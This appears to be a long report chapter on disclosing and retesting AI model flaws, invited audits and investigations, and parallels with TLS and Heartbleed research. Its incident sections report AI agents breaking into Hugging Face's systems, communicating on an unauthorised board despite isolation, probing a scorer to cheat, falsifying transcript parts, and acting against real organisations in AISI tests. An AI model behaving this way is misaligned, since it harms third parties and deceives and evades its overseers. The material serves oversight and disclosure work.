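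OpenAI also has different disclosure rules for flaws it finds and flaws reported to it. *Scaling coordinated vulnerability disclosure* (2025) set no default deadline for flaws OpenAI found in other people's software, because complex ones might take longer to fix. For flaws in OpenAI's own systems, a 2023 version of its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy* required finders to keep the details confidential until the company authorised their release, which it aimed to do within 90 days. The policy also denied legal protection to anyone who threatened full disclosure when reporting a flaw. A researcher who intends to publish on a fixed date should check the current wording and present the date as their normal practice, not as a way to extract a concession.

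Evaluators admitted under the European Union's Code of Practice have a firmer right to publish than other researchers, and normally have to wait no more than 30 business days. Others can set their own deadline, but a developer may respond by closing their account.

The right length for an embargo depends on the flaw. All the arguments for one assume that an attacker could use the details. If a chatbot gives wrong medical advice to people who ask ordinary questions, publication gives attackers little and lets users protect themselves. The researcher might give the developer a few days to check the facts, but there is little reason to wait for a fix. A hidden instruction that makes an AI agent send its user's files to someone else is much closer to a software vulnerability, so the case for a deadline is stronger.

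When to publish also depends on whether the model is hosted or open-weight. Customers don't have to install anything when a provider fixes a hosted model, so there is less reason to wait another month after the fix. A deadline may get a better version of an open-weight model released sooner, but some people will still be running the old version when the details come out.

Publishing a flaw can also put other developers' models at risk if they have the same flaw. Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* argued that developers need a process for telling one another about significant risks and how to reduce them. Until such sharing is routine, the researcher should give every affected developer the same publication date.

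### Withholding dangerous details

A researcher can disclose that a flaw exists without publishing how to exploit it. Project Zero has been trying a similar approach for software since July 2025. Willis (2025) explained that, within about a week of reporting a vulnerability, the team would name the vendor and product and give the dates of the report and the deadline. Project Zero considers this safe because all complex software has vulnerabilities, so an attacker learns almost nothing from being told that a particular product has one.

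Project Zero later publishes much more, often including code that demonstrates the flaw. It argues that attackers can rarely use this code as is, because it usually covers only one step of an attack and they would have to build the rest. This argument applies less well to jailbreaks. If a single prompt gets a model to explain how to make a weapon, anyone with an account can copy and use it immediately. The model's answer may also be dangerous, and it remains so after the developer has fixed the jailbreak.

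In such a case, the public version could give the model and version, the dates, the general kind of harm, the number of trials and successes, and the developer's response. It would leave out the prompt and the answers. Describing the technique helps other researchers look for the same weakness, but it also gives attackers a starting point.

Readers then have to take the most important evidence on trust. One remedy is to show the full record to a few people who can judge it. CERT/CC shares reports before publication with people it trusts who can help with a solution. Project Zero normally refuses to do this because it has seen such sharing lead to leaks and slower fixes. But when a finding may never be published in full, some sharing is hard to avoid, since otherwise only the researcher and the developer could say whether it was true. The researcher should keep the group small and include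 someone independent of both the researcher and the developer.

A researcher can publish a cryptographic hash of the full transcripts when reporting the flaw, to prove later that they have not been altered since. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing even one letter of the file gives a different string, and nobody can work backwards from the string to the file. If the transcripts come out later, anyone can calculate their hash and compare it with the published one.

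Anthropic's ledger lists a hash for each software flaw before Anthropic reveals any details. The hash can show that the record hasn't changed, but not that its claims are true. It also can't prove when the researcher wrote the record unless there is independent evidence of when the hash was posted. Anthropic takes the dates in the ledger from its own records and acknowledges that some may be earlier than the hash.

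### Planning a retest

A developer's statement that it has fixed a flaw is worth checking because, according to Project Zero, vendors' first patches have sometimes been incomplete or have introduced another vulnerability. Project Zero has also had long exchanges with vendors about whether a flaw counted as fixed, particularly when the code wasn't public or didn't ship to users. Some vendors now protect users without a patch, for example by temporarily disabling part of a program. This can work well, but the flaw may return when the vendor turns that part back on.

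Outsiders can't read the changes to a hosted model, so they have to judge a fix by the model's answers. The developer may have corrected only the answers to the reported inputs, a risk that Casper and colleagues raised about audits. A retest therefore needs inputs that the developer has not seen.

The researcher should prepare the retest before sending the first report, while the flaw still works:

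1. Write several versions of the input that trigger the same flaw in different words or settings. Include some in the report and keep the rest private.
2. Record how often each version succeeds, along with the exact model version, product, settings and scoring rule.
3. When the developer announces a fix, ask what it changed, when, and in which products and versions.
4. Repeat the reported inputs under the same conditions, with enough trials to support a comparison.
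5. Try the private inputs in the same way.
6. Send harmless requests on the same subject, to see whether the fix also blocks legitimate use.
7. Test any other products or models that had the flaw, and repeat the whole retest when the provider releases a new version.

Suppose the reported inputs succeeded in 60 of 100 trials before the fix, and the private ones did about as well. If both now fail in all 100 trials, the fix probably addresses the cause, although the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%. If the reported inputs always fail but the private ones still succeed in 45 of 100 trials, the developer has mostly blocked the examples it was given. If the model now refuses the harmless requests too, the developer may have made it refuse the whole subject.

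Each private input is useful only while it stays private. Once the researcher has sent it to the provider, it may be in the provider's logs, and a later improvement on that input could come from a correction that covers little else. A researcher who expects to test several versions should divide the private inputs into groups and use a new group each time.

A fix can also make later research harder. For example, if a provider stopped returning log-probabilities because they could reveal commercial secrets, researchers would lose one of their most efficient tools for checking the provider's other fixes.

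If the retest fails, the researcher has to decide whether to give the developer more time. Ideally, the first report settles this, for example by allowing one short extension if the developer is actively working on a better fix. Project Zero uses a simpler rule for software. It keeps the same publication date, but still tracks whether vendors have fixed the bugs it reported and says so if they haven't. A researcher who follows that rule for a model should publish the retest results with the finding, and include the date of the last test and the model version tested so that readers know how old the evidence is.

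## Judging audits and investigations carried out by invitation

Testing from outside cannot find flaws in a developer's internal records or in a model it has never released. An invited evaluator may find them by reading internal documents and raw logs and questioning the people who made the decisions. Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely reveals the exact conditions of a developer's tests, or whether the developer softened or withheld bad results.

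In return, the developer usually gains some control over the questions, the timing and the published text.

### Questions to ask about an invited report

A good report on invited work answers these questions itself:

- Who chose the evaluator, and who chose what it would investigate?
- Who paid, in money or in kind, and does the evaluator hope for more work or access?
- What did the evaluator see, who selected it, and what did the developer refuse?
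- How long did the evaluator have, and did it finish early enough to affect a decision?
- Who could change or hold back the text, and does the report mark what they took out?

A developer's power to remove passages from a report matters most when the findings are reassuring, though it doesn't make them false. Any embarrassing facts left in the report are probably right, but if there are none, the reader can't tell whether there were any to find.

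Many developers publish too little to answer even the first question. Brundage and colleagues found that system cards, the documents developers publish about new models, sometimes mention outside evaluators without naming them. Such a mention deserves little more weight than the developer's own word.

### Auditing whole companies

Brundage and colleagues propose a more demanding kind of invited work, which they call frontier AI auditing. Auditors would use confidential information to check a developer's safety and security claims, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and good industry practice. They would cover deliberate misuse, unintended AI behaviour, theft of data or weights, and social harms such as emotional dependence on a chatbot.

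The audit would cover the whole company, including its computing hardware and how it makes decisions, to avoid the abstraction error of judging a company by one product. A developer's main chat assistant may be well protected while an internal tool with wider permissions is not. The company may also guard its public interface carefully but store the model's weights insecurely, in which case anyone who stole them could run the model without its filters.

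Audits can't all provide the same confidence, so the proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which describe how far others can rely on the auditor's conclusion. They are separate from the access levels AL1 to AL3, which describe what an evaluator receives.

| Level | Length | What auditors see | What they can establish | What they may miss | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with filters they can switch off; some internal documents | No glaring problems in one system | Differences between documents and practice; anything the company hides | $300,000–$600,000 |
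| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access, detailed safety documents, staff interviews, records of computing use | Whether the company followed its own rules in the areas examined | Problems elsewhere; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; any process or decision | Most concealment, including major undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
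| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, surprise inspections, several independent teams | Deliberate deception, even on a fairly small scale | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. They thought AAL-2 would be achievable by mid-2026. If significant investment began soon, they thought AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year. Those last two dates look optimistic, since the same paper calls AAL-3 at least very difficult today and AAL-4 infeasible.

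The limits of the lower levels are easy to overlook. After three weeks at AAL-1, an auditor might report finding no evidence that a system can reliably assist with novel cyberattacks, but the system might still be able to do so.

Under the proposal, each finding would also list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety settings and how customers access the model. If one of these changed materially, the finding would lapse or carry a warning until the auditor had reviewed it. Auditors would review slow-changing matters such as governance once or twice a year, return after a major release or serious incident, and monitor the API's behaviour automatically.

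Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has agreed on which changes are material. Findings would lapse almost as soon as they appeared if every small update counted, but counting too few could leave customers relying on an audit of a system they no longer had. Uninvited researchers could help by using the tests that detect a change in an endpoint from its answers. These could show that a hosted model had changed since its last audit, though not necessarily how it had changed.

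### Payment, capture and empty formality

The simplest way to fund an audit is for the audited company to pay. Brundage and colleagues insist that the fee not depend on the result, but they don't think that is enough. An auditor with a fixed fee may still want next year's contract. Other industries have had recurring problems after letting companies choose their own auditors.

Rules in other fields often treat a client as a threat to an auditor's independence once it provides 10% or 15% of the auditor's annual fees. There are so few frontier developers that a specialist auditor could easily get a larger share than that from one of them. Brundage and colleagues propose public registers of auditors' financial ties, waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers, and a ban on lead auditors holding shares directly in the company they audit. At AAL-3, someone other than the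 company would have to pay for the audit. They want to see progress by the end of 2026 on other ways of paying for audits.

Working without a fee removes only part of an evaluator's conflict of interest. An unpaid evaluator that depends on the developer for access still has a reason not to offend it.

Critics can also object to the cost. A million dollars is little to a company that spends billions on computing, but it could be prohibitive for a small laboratory. The shortage of qualified people may be harder to overcome. Many experts hold shares in the companies they would have to examine, and Brundage and colleagues would allow some of them to join an audit in a limited role if they disclosed their holdings. That is practical, but the public would have to trust people who could lose money if the audit went badly.

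A more serious objection is that audits could become a formality. Customers and investors might accept a certificate without asking what the auditor had checked, and developers would then have little reason to pay for a thorough audit. Brundage and colleagues recognise this danger and propose a body to oversee auditors, modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of companies listed on US stock exchanges. The body could withdraw accreditation from a careless auditor, but it would help less when a company misled a careful one, because audits at the two lower levels assume that the company isn't actively deceiving its auditors.

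The paper's contributors include people from METR, Apollo Research and UL Solutions, which have an interest in the matter because they could carry out such audits. The paper describes METR's review of an Anthropic risk report as one of the first AAL-1 audits, and three of the paper's co-authors work at METR. These interests are a reason to look for outside support for the claim that AAL-1 is worth its price, though they don't undermine the case against companies checking their own work.

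### METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face's systems. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, attribute about 95% of the agents to an unreleased research model. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes this model as an internal prototype that the company never intended to release. The remaining roughly 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, but OpenAI had switched off the filters that block hacking requests. The findings are therefore weak evidence of what an ordinary customer would encounter.

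OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control, to investigate the agents' behaviour. OpenAI (2026) announced the assessment on 29 July, the day the parties agreed on seven questions. Six closely resembled questions METR had already proposed for such investigations. OpenAI requested the remaining one, about whether the test itself had contributed to the misbehaviour.

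The agreement excluded several important subjects:

- whether the incident was part of a wider pattern
- how the behaviour had arisen in training
- whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked
- how well OpenAI had investigated, and whether its planned changes were adequate

It also set the dates. The agents' compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure continued after 13 July, but the investigators had to stop there.

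Two METR staff and Redwood's chief scientist first spent two days at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI invited them back twice, for six days in all. They spoke in some depth with nine researchers and received about 1.2 million entries from a message board the agents had set up without permission. They also read or searched about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' unedited reasoning.

The return visits produced much better evidence. At first, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the break-in. They later received nearly 1,200, including some duplicates, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the board. To check how complete this set was, they drew 100 messages at random from the board and tried to find the agent that had written each one. They concluded that they had transcripts from the agents behind well over 95% of the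 board's activity, although parts of many transcripts were missing. An evaluator who can't collect records directly could also test one set of a developer's data against another in this way, though the method depends on the developer supplying both honestly.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had communicated on the board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's automated scorer worked. Many of the test's tasks were impossible to complete in the permitted way, which pushed agents to look for ways to cheat. These findings are easier to believe because they reflect poorly on OpenAI.

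The investigators also couldn't send requests to the research model, so they couldn't test whether it would misbehave in other conditions. OpenAI said its own researchers couldn't use it either. The three investigators had far too much text to read themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the incident. It often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing and made mistakes that the investigators didn't catch for some time. They found no case of it lying to them but weren't confident they would have noticed. Agents had also falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts.

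METR and Redwood took no payment, but OpenAI gave them free use of GPT-5.6 Sol, worth about $400,000 at customer prices. That sum alone falls within the range Brundage and colleagues estimate for an entire AAL-1 audit, so that estimate may be too low for investigations that have to search huge numbers of transcripts.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except the general scope and terms of the work. A statement at the top says that, apart from cuts marked in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions. One marked cut concerns how OpenAI trained and used the research model. The investigators also changed the structure, emphasis and tone after OpenAI commented. Changes of emphasis are much harder for readers to detect and allow for than marked cuts.

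In comments on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, one reader argued that the report was not independent in any sense, because OpenAI could edit it and could decline to invite the same people next time. Another objected to the small team and narrow questions. Others replied that OpenAI had let the investigators return for more data, and that the report was much better than having only OpenAI's account.

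Both sides are partly right. The report is good evidence of what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, but it provides almost no evidence on whether OpenAI's training or safeguards were to blame. OpenAI's own report, which the investigators didn't see before publication, is not independent evidence on that question. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated for their causes in training, ideally by independent researchers.

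### The UK institute's 122 runs

In the same month, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a test in which agents attempted a hacking challenge on simulated networks. AISI ran the test 122 times with seven models, giving the agents open internet access and switching off the developers' cyber filters, though not necessarily every other safeguard. In 10 runs, agents went beyond the test and acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions and found no resulting harm.

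Anthropic's Mythos 5 accounted for 17 of the actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol for the other two. Both models were already in use, but neither was available to buyers in the form AISI tested.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The table is a poor basis for ranking Mythos 5 and Sol. A gap as large as theirs would appear by chance only about 2% of the time if the runs were independent, but some agents used accounts and material that an earlier agent had left behind, and a single agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the challenge by the intended route. The clean record of the other five models is even weaker evidence, since they had an average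 of only nine runs each.

AISI examined its own test, and no developer chose it to investigate or set its questions. This gave it complete access to the runs, but also a reason to present its conduct well. Its account is still fairly candid. AISI admits that it was too slow to reconsider open internet access as models improved, and that it had no system designed to watch the runs as they happened. The unauthorised behaviour began on 25 July. General security monitoring raised an alert on 28 July, and staff stopped the runs within about an hour.

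AISI planned to have METR review the incident but was still settling the scope when it published its account. METR is not publicly known to have completed the review. Until it does, readers have only AISI's explanation of why its safeguards failed, much as they have only OpenAI's explanation of why OpenAI's safeguards failed.

The institute now intends to justify internet access case by case, watch tests in real time, and check that agents can complete each task in the intended way. Anyone who tests agents should do the same, especially uninvited researchers. If an agent contacts strangers, a government institute can call the affected company and explain, but a researcher with an ordinary account may lose the account, and probably the protection of any safe harbour.

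### Evaluators inside the company

After these incidents, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to bring outside evaluators into their companies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed the idea in a September 2026 essay, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

Anthropic began carrying out its promise in October. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started receiving access similar to an employee's. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. OpenAI is not publicly known to have embedded any evaluators by December.

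METR has a stronger right to publish at Anthropic than it had at OpenAI in August. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices, though it can require cuts within narrow categories, including customer data, legally privileged information and details of the model's architecture. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that METR may publicly challenge a cut without revealing the removed material. Readers would then at least know that there was a dispute and roughly what it was about.

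Anthropic doesn't offer these terms to every evaluator. It is developing three tiers:

1. Evaluators investigate a narrow subject and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
2. They receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to cuts that they can challenge in public.
3. They have access similar to an employee's, with much the same publication rights as in the second tier.

METR is the only evaluator known to be in the third tier. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic must approve any review SecureBio publishes, which readers should remember if the review is favourable. Anthropic says it may expand SecureBio's rights later. It is also working with Accenture and is in early talks with Hugging Face and others.

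The stronger terms were hard to secure. According to a Reuters report cited by NDTV, Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks of trade secrets. This is a problem for evaluators because some trade secrets affect risk. For instance, a model's architecture could determine whether it reasons in words that people can read and monitor.

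Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking, where supervisors station inspectors permanently inside the largest banks. Both involve working on site and daily contact with the company, but banks must admit inspectors by law, while METR is at Anthropic by invitation. Anthropic also says that evaluators should not depend operationally on the company they evaluate, yet a team that works in Anthropic's offices and on its laptops can't continue without its cooperation.

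METR has also become central to scrutiny of the whole industry. It has investigated OpenAI's agents, now works inside Anthropic, and has been chosen by AISI to review AISI's incident. Its experience with several developers should help it recognise a weak practice or an implausible excuse. But if METR tends to overlook some kind of problem, all of these reviews may miss it. Brundage and colleagues recommend a broad pool of auditors partly for this reason.

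### What the law requires

Most invited work still depends on companies keeping their promises. Six companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Anthropic says the signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, so breaking that pledge isn't illegal. Each company can also choose whom it works with, so the accord doesn't help researchers who aren't invited.

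Illinois goes further with SB 315, which will require the developers it covers to have an audit every year from 2028. A legal duty makes it harder for a company to cancel an audit when it expects bad news. But the law gives access to the auditor, and other researchers benefit only if they can read the results. For example, a researcher who reads a finding that a safeguard works could test that safeguard on the public product and report any difference.

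Two California bills introduced in 2025 deal with the auditors themselves. As introduced, AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and let members of the public report misconduct by them. This could help a buyer find out who had signed an audit and give an outsider somewhere to complain about a bad one. SB 813, as introduced, would have let the state's Attorney General designate private organisations to certify AI models, with some protection in court for developers whose models passed. That protection would make a certificate valuable, so developers would have more reason to look for a lenient certifier. Neither bill, as introduced, would have opened models to testing by uninvited researchers. Legislators later changed both bills, so anyone relying on them should check the current text and whether it is in force.

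The European Commission has the strongest power to inspect, and has been able to use it since August 2026. Article 92 of the AI Act lets it evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, or when the developer has supplied insufficient information. It can demand access to the model, including its source code, through an API or other technical means, and can fine a developer that refuses.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf. They would have access that the developer hadn't agreed to, although the Commission would choose them and decide what they examined. Other researchers can't demand an inspection, but they can influence what the Commission investigates. The Act also provides for a panel of independent scientists who can formally alert the Commission's AI Office to a dangerous model. A researcher who has found a serious flaw using an ordinary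 account could send the evidence to the AI Office, which can ask the developer for records that outsiders can't see.

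## How analysis of internet protocols and software compares

Researchers can study internet protocols without a developer's invitation. A protocol is a set of rules for the messages that computers exchange. Transport Layer Security (TLS), for example, encrypts traffic between a browser and any website whose address begins with "https". The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an open standards body, publishes the TLS specification, so anyone can read it, write software that follows it and look for ways to break it.

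Outsiders have found flaws in TLS and its predecessor, SSL, since the 1990s, but for years they found most of them after release. For the latest version, TLS 1.3, the IETF asked outsiders to analyze the design while it was still changing.

### TLS up to version 1.2

Netscape, the company behind an early web browser, released the Secure Sockets Layer (SSL) protocol in 1995. The IETF took it over, renamed it Transport Layer Security (TLS) and issued version 1.0 in 1999. Versions 1.1 and 1.2 followed in 2006 and 2008. *Reactive and Proactive Standardisation of TLS* (Paterson and van der Merwe, 2016) contrasts the IETF's handling of these versions with its work on TLS 1.3. *An Analysis of the Transport Layer Security Protocol*, van der Merwe's 2018 doctoral thesis, describes the development cycle of the earlier versions as "design, release, break, patch".

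One flaw went through this cycle several times. At the start of a connection, the browser encrypts a secret and sends it to the server, and both derive their keys from it. In 1998 the cryptographer Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that an attacker who had recorded the encrypted secret could send the server altered versions of it. The server's error messages revealed whether each version had the right format once decrypted. With enough attempts, the attacker could work out the original secret and read the traffic.

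Under TLS 1.0, servers were supposed to hide the error by continuing with a random secret. Researchers then found other clues that revealed the same information. In 2016, the DROWN attack exploited servers that still supported SSL 2, an obsolete version of the protocol, to break connections that used newer versions. A safer way of formatting the secret already existed, but the IETF had kept the old one in TLS 1.1 and 1.2 so that new software would work with old.

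Van der Merwe finds that the people who maintained TLS often waited for a working attack before they replaced a weak part. TLS 1.1's designers, for example, knowingly left a tiny timing difference that they thought nobody could exploit. AlFardan and Paterson exploited it in 2013, and fixing it in OpenSSL, which many web servers use for TLS, took about 500 lines of new code.

The encryption method RC4 also stayed in use for years after researchers found weaknesses in it. A 2013 attack needed up to 17 billion encrypted copies of a login cookie and around 2,000 hours, so many website operators saw little practical danger. In February 2015, about three-quarters of some 150,000 surveyed sites still allowed RC4. Van der Merwe and two colleagues developed an attack on passwords that needed between 67 million and 268 million encrypted copies. They wanted to make RC4 indefensible, but the IETF had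 already deprecated it when their paper appeared.

Under this system, researchers gained the most recognition by producing and promoting dramatic attacks. Users of the published standard were exposed in the meantime.

### TLS 1.3 and the flaw in a draft

The IETF began drafting TLS 1.3 in the spring of 2014. It published one draft after another and encouraged researchers to attack them. It also removed features that had caused trouble, including RC4 and data compression. In February 2016 researchers presented their analyses to the designers at a workshop called "TLS Ready or Not?".

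Better tools also helped, including Tamarin, a program that tries to prove that a protocol has a given security property or to find a sequence of messages that breaks it. In *Automated Analysis of TLS 1.3*, Cremers, Horvat and colleagues (2016) used Tamarin to prove the main security properties of draft 10. They then added a feature that the IETF was planning to include. When they couldn't prove that the extended version was secure, they looked more closely and found an attack.

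The feature applied when a browser reconnected to a server. After their first connection, the two keep a shared secret, and a label that identifies it, so that they can reconnect quickly. Under the proposal, the server could then ask the user to prove their identity by signing a summary of the messages exchanged so far. In the attack, Alice is the user, Charlie runs a server that she trusts, and Bob runs the server that Charlie wants to deceive.

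1. Alice connects to Charlie, and Charlie connects separately to Bob. Alice and Charlie now share one secret, and Charlie and Bob share another. Charlie gives Alice's secret the same label that Bob chose for his.
2. Alice reconnects to Charlie and sends a random number that should make the connection unique. Charlie reconnects to Bob with the same number, then passes Bob's random number back to Alice. The two connections have different keys, all of which Charlie knows, but the messages in the summary are identical.
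3. Charlie asks Bob for something that requires proof of identity. Bob requests a signature, and Charlie forwards the request to Alice. She signs because she thinks she is identifying herself to Charlie.
4. Charlie sends Alice's signature to Bob. It matches the messages Bob has seen, so Bob accepts Charlie as Alice.

The attack worked because the signature didn't cover anything that tied it to one connection. The fix was to make the signature also cover a message called "Finished", which each side calculates from the shared secret. Since Charlie's two connections use different secrets, their Finished messages would differ and Bob would reject the signature.

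Scott (2015), one of Cremers's co-authors, reported the attack to the working group's public mailing list on 31 October 2015 in *Revision 10*. A proposal to include the Finished message already existed, but the group hadn't known that security depended on including it. Draft 11 adopted both the feature and the remedy. Scott could publish every detail immediately because no released version of TLS contained the feature, so there were no users to protect with an embargo.

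The analysis took about six person-months. The IETF kept changing the design, so by draft 21 van der Merwe and her colleagues had to build what was effectively a new model. *A Comprehensive Symbolic Analysis of TLS 1.3* (Cremers, Horvat and colleagues, 2017) calls the project an "unprecedented joint design effort" with academics. The draft 21 analysis proved most of the required properties, but found that the client and server could disagree about whether the user had proved their identity.

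A proof also covers only what its formal model includes. Tamarin analyses usually assume that the underlying encryption is perfect. Researchers had published several security proofs for earlier versions of TLS before the Triple Handshake attack of 2014, but none had fully considered the attack's combination of different ways to start and resume a connection.

The IETF published the finished standard in August 2018, and the working group still discusses its security in public. For example, Sardar (2026) posted in June to a mailing-list thread about the robustness of a key-exchange method meant to withstand quantum computers.

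### What outsiders measured after Heartbleed

Outsiders can also measure how safely people use a deployed protocol. The best-known example came after Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, was disclosed on 7 April 2014.

TLS has an optional "heartbeat" feature that lets one computer check whether the other is still there. The first computer sends some data and states its length, and the second sends the same data back. OpenSSL didn't check the stated length. An attacker could send a few characters, claim to have sent 64 kilobytes, and receive whatever was next in the server's memory, including passwords or the server's secret key.

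In *The Matter of Heartbleed*, Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues (2014) found a harmless way to test servers for the Heartbleed bug. They sent heartbeat requests that contained no data and gave a length of zero. Correct software ignores such a request, while vulnerable software returns a little random padding. This let them identify vulnerable servers without seeing private data. They didn't ask each operator's permission first.

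Many large sites had repaired their servers before the scans began, so the researchers had to estimate how many had been vulnerable. They looked at HTTPS sites among the million most popular websites and calculated two limits:

- For the upper limit, they used their first scan. About 60% of the sites supported heartbeats, and 91% of those ran web server software known to be affected. Multiplying the two gives 55%.
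- For the lower limit, they used survey data from before the disclosure. About 32.6% of sites supported TLS 1.1 or 1.2, which OpenSSL had introduced in the same release as heartbeats, and 72.7% of those ran affected server software. This gives 24%.

Two days after the disclosure, 11% of the sites were still vulnerable, so operators had repaired between half and four-fifths of the affected sites. Repairs then slowed, and 3.1% of the sites remained vulnerable on 4 June.

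The team also scanned random samples of the whole public internet and estimated that 5.9% of all HTTPS servers, or about 2 million, were vulnerable on 9 April. Kudelski Security's *Heartbleed lets patch the internet* (2014) reports that the company's independent scan found 1.76 million vulnerable servers the next day, or 6.0% of those that answered, and 1.47 million three days later. Outsiders can rarely confirm each other's results this closely on a hosted AI model, since they may not be testing the same system.

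The scanner recorded a server as safe when it took too long to answer, which Durumeric and colleagues estimate happened with 6.5% to 10.5% of servers. Someone testing an AI model would make the same mistake by counting a failed request as a refusal.

Three weeks after the disclosure, the researchers began warning the operators of about 150,000 servers that were still vulnerable. They randomly split 4,648 contact addresses into two groups, emailed one group on 28 April and the other on 7 May, and kept scanning.

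| | Warned on 28 April | Not yet warned |
|---|---|---|
| Had begun to patch after one day | 20.6% | 10.8% |
| Had begun to patch after eight days | 39.5% | 26.8% |

Warned operators were 47% more likely to have started patching within eight days. The earlier email went to operators chosen at random, so the warning is the best explanation for the difference. Nearly 200 of the first emails never arrived, so the effect on people who received one was probably larger. However, operators counted as having started if they had repaired at least one server. Both groups later reached about 57%, which suggests the earlier warning brought repairs forward. This comparison can't show how many operators would never have acted without a warning.

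Seventeen operators answered a follow-up survey, and all of them already knew about Heartbleed. Some said their own scans must have missed the servers on the list. Of the 59 people who replied personally to the first emails, 54 were positive, and two questioned whether the scan was legal.

### The conditions that made this possible

Five conditions made this work possible for TLS. Researchers had a public specification and could run their own copy of the software, and each version stayed fixed while they studied it. The specification defined security precisely enough for them to prove or disprove claims about it. For instance, the TLS 1.3 draft required that the browser and server end up with the same keys and that nobody else know them. The IETF could also change the standard when someone found a flaw.

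Other kinds of software meet fewer of these conditions, and AI models fewer still.

| | Public specification | Copy to test at home | Fixed version | Clear definition of a security failure | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protocol | Yes, in detail | Yes; anyone can write or download one | Yes | Yes, often precise enough for a proof | A standards body, followed by software makers and operators |
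| Open-source program | The code is public; written requirements vary | Yes, with source code | Yes | For many flaws, such as reading forbidden memory | Its maintainers, or anyone for their own copy |
| Closed program on one's own computer | Usually only a manual | Yes, without source code | Yes, until an update | For many of the same flaws | The vendor, though users may have to install the update |
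| Hosted web service | Usually only instructions for use | No | No | For many flaws, such as access to another customer's data | The provider, for everyone at once |
| Open-weight model | No full account of correct behaviour | Yes, often without the training data | Yes | For few harmful answers | The developer, through a new release, or anyone for their own copy |
| Hosted model | No full account of correct behaviour | No | Sometimes, under a version name | For few harmful answers, though clear for data leaks | The provider, for everyone at once |

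A hosted model is more like a web service than a protocol. Providers can change hosted models and web services overnight, and researchers need accounts to test them, so the terms of service can restrict the tests. This similarity is also why developers' bug bounties work well for the ordinary web-service flaws that lead to stolen accounts and leaked data.

Even so, failures are easier to recognize and trace in a web service than in an AI model. If a shop's website shows one customer another customer's orders, everyone can agree that it has failed, and an engineer can usually find the faulty code. Rescorla (2026), in *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*, explains that programmers write rules for ordinary software, so its behaviour is largely predictable, especially in normal use. Training can't fully determine how an AI model will respond to a new input, even one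 that closely resembles its training data. A model may therefore pass a test and still misbehave on a slightly different request.

Rescorla edited the TLS 1.3 specification, so he knows from experience how much a precise standard can achieve. His description of AI models is good reason to doubt that anyone could write a comparably precise standard for everything a chat assistant might say.

An open-weight model is closer to a program on one's own computer, because a researcher can keep an exact copy and let someone else check the result. But weights are much harder to interpret than readable source code. An engineer could trace the Heartbleed bug to a missing length check, while a researcher who can see every weight in a model can rarely identify the ones that caused a harmful answer and say what they should have been.

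It may also be unclear whether the answer was wrong at all, as the judges in the OLMo exercise found. Other developers can follow the organisers of that exercise and document definite claims about particular uses, for example that a model won't recommend doses of medicine. Outsiders could then test those claims, although even a long list would leave most of the model's behaviour undefined.

### Unnoticed flaws and slow repairs

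OpenSSL's source code was public, but that didn't protect users from Heartbleed. The project released the faulty code on 14 March 2012, and nobody is known to have noticed the flaw for about two years. Durumeric and colleagues think a code review would probably have found it, but OpenSSL received very little support even though most secure websites depended on it.

Neel Mehta of Google discovered the flaw on 21 March 2014, and the Finnish security company Codenomicon found it independently on 2 April, the day after Google told OpenSSL's maintainers. The two discoveries led to a hurried disclosure. Some companies, such as Cloudflare and Akamai, had already protected their servers, while Cisco and the makers of Ubuntu, a widely used operating system, learned of the flaw when the public did.

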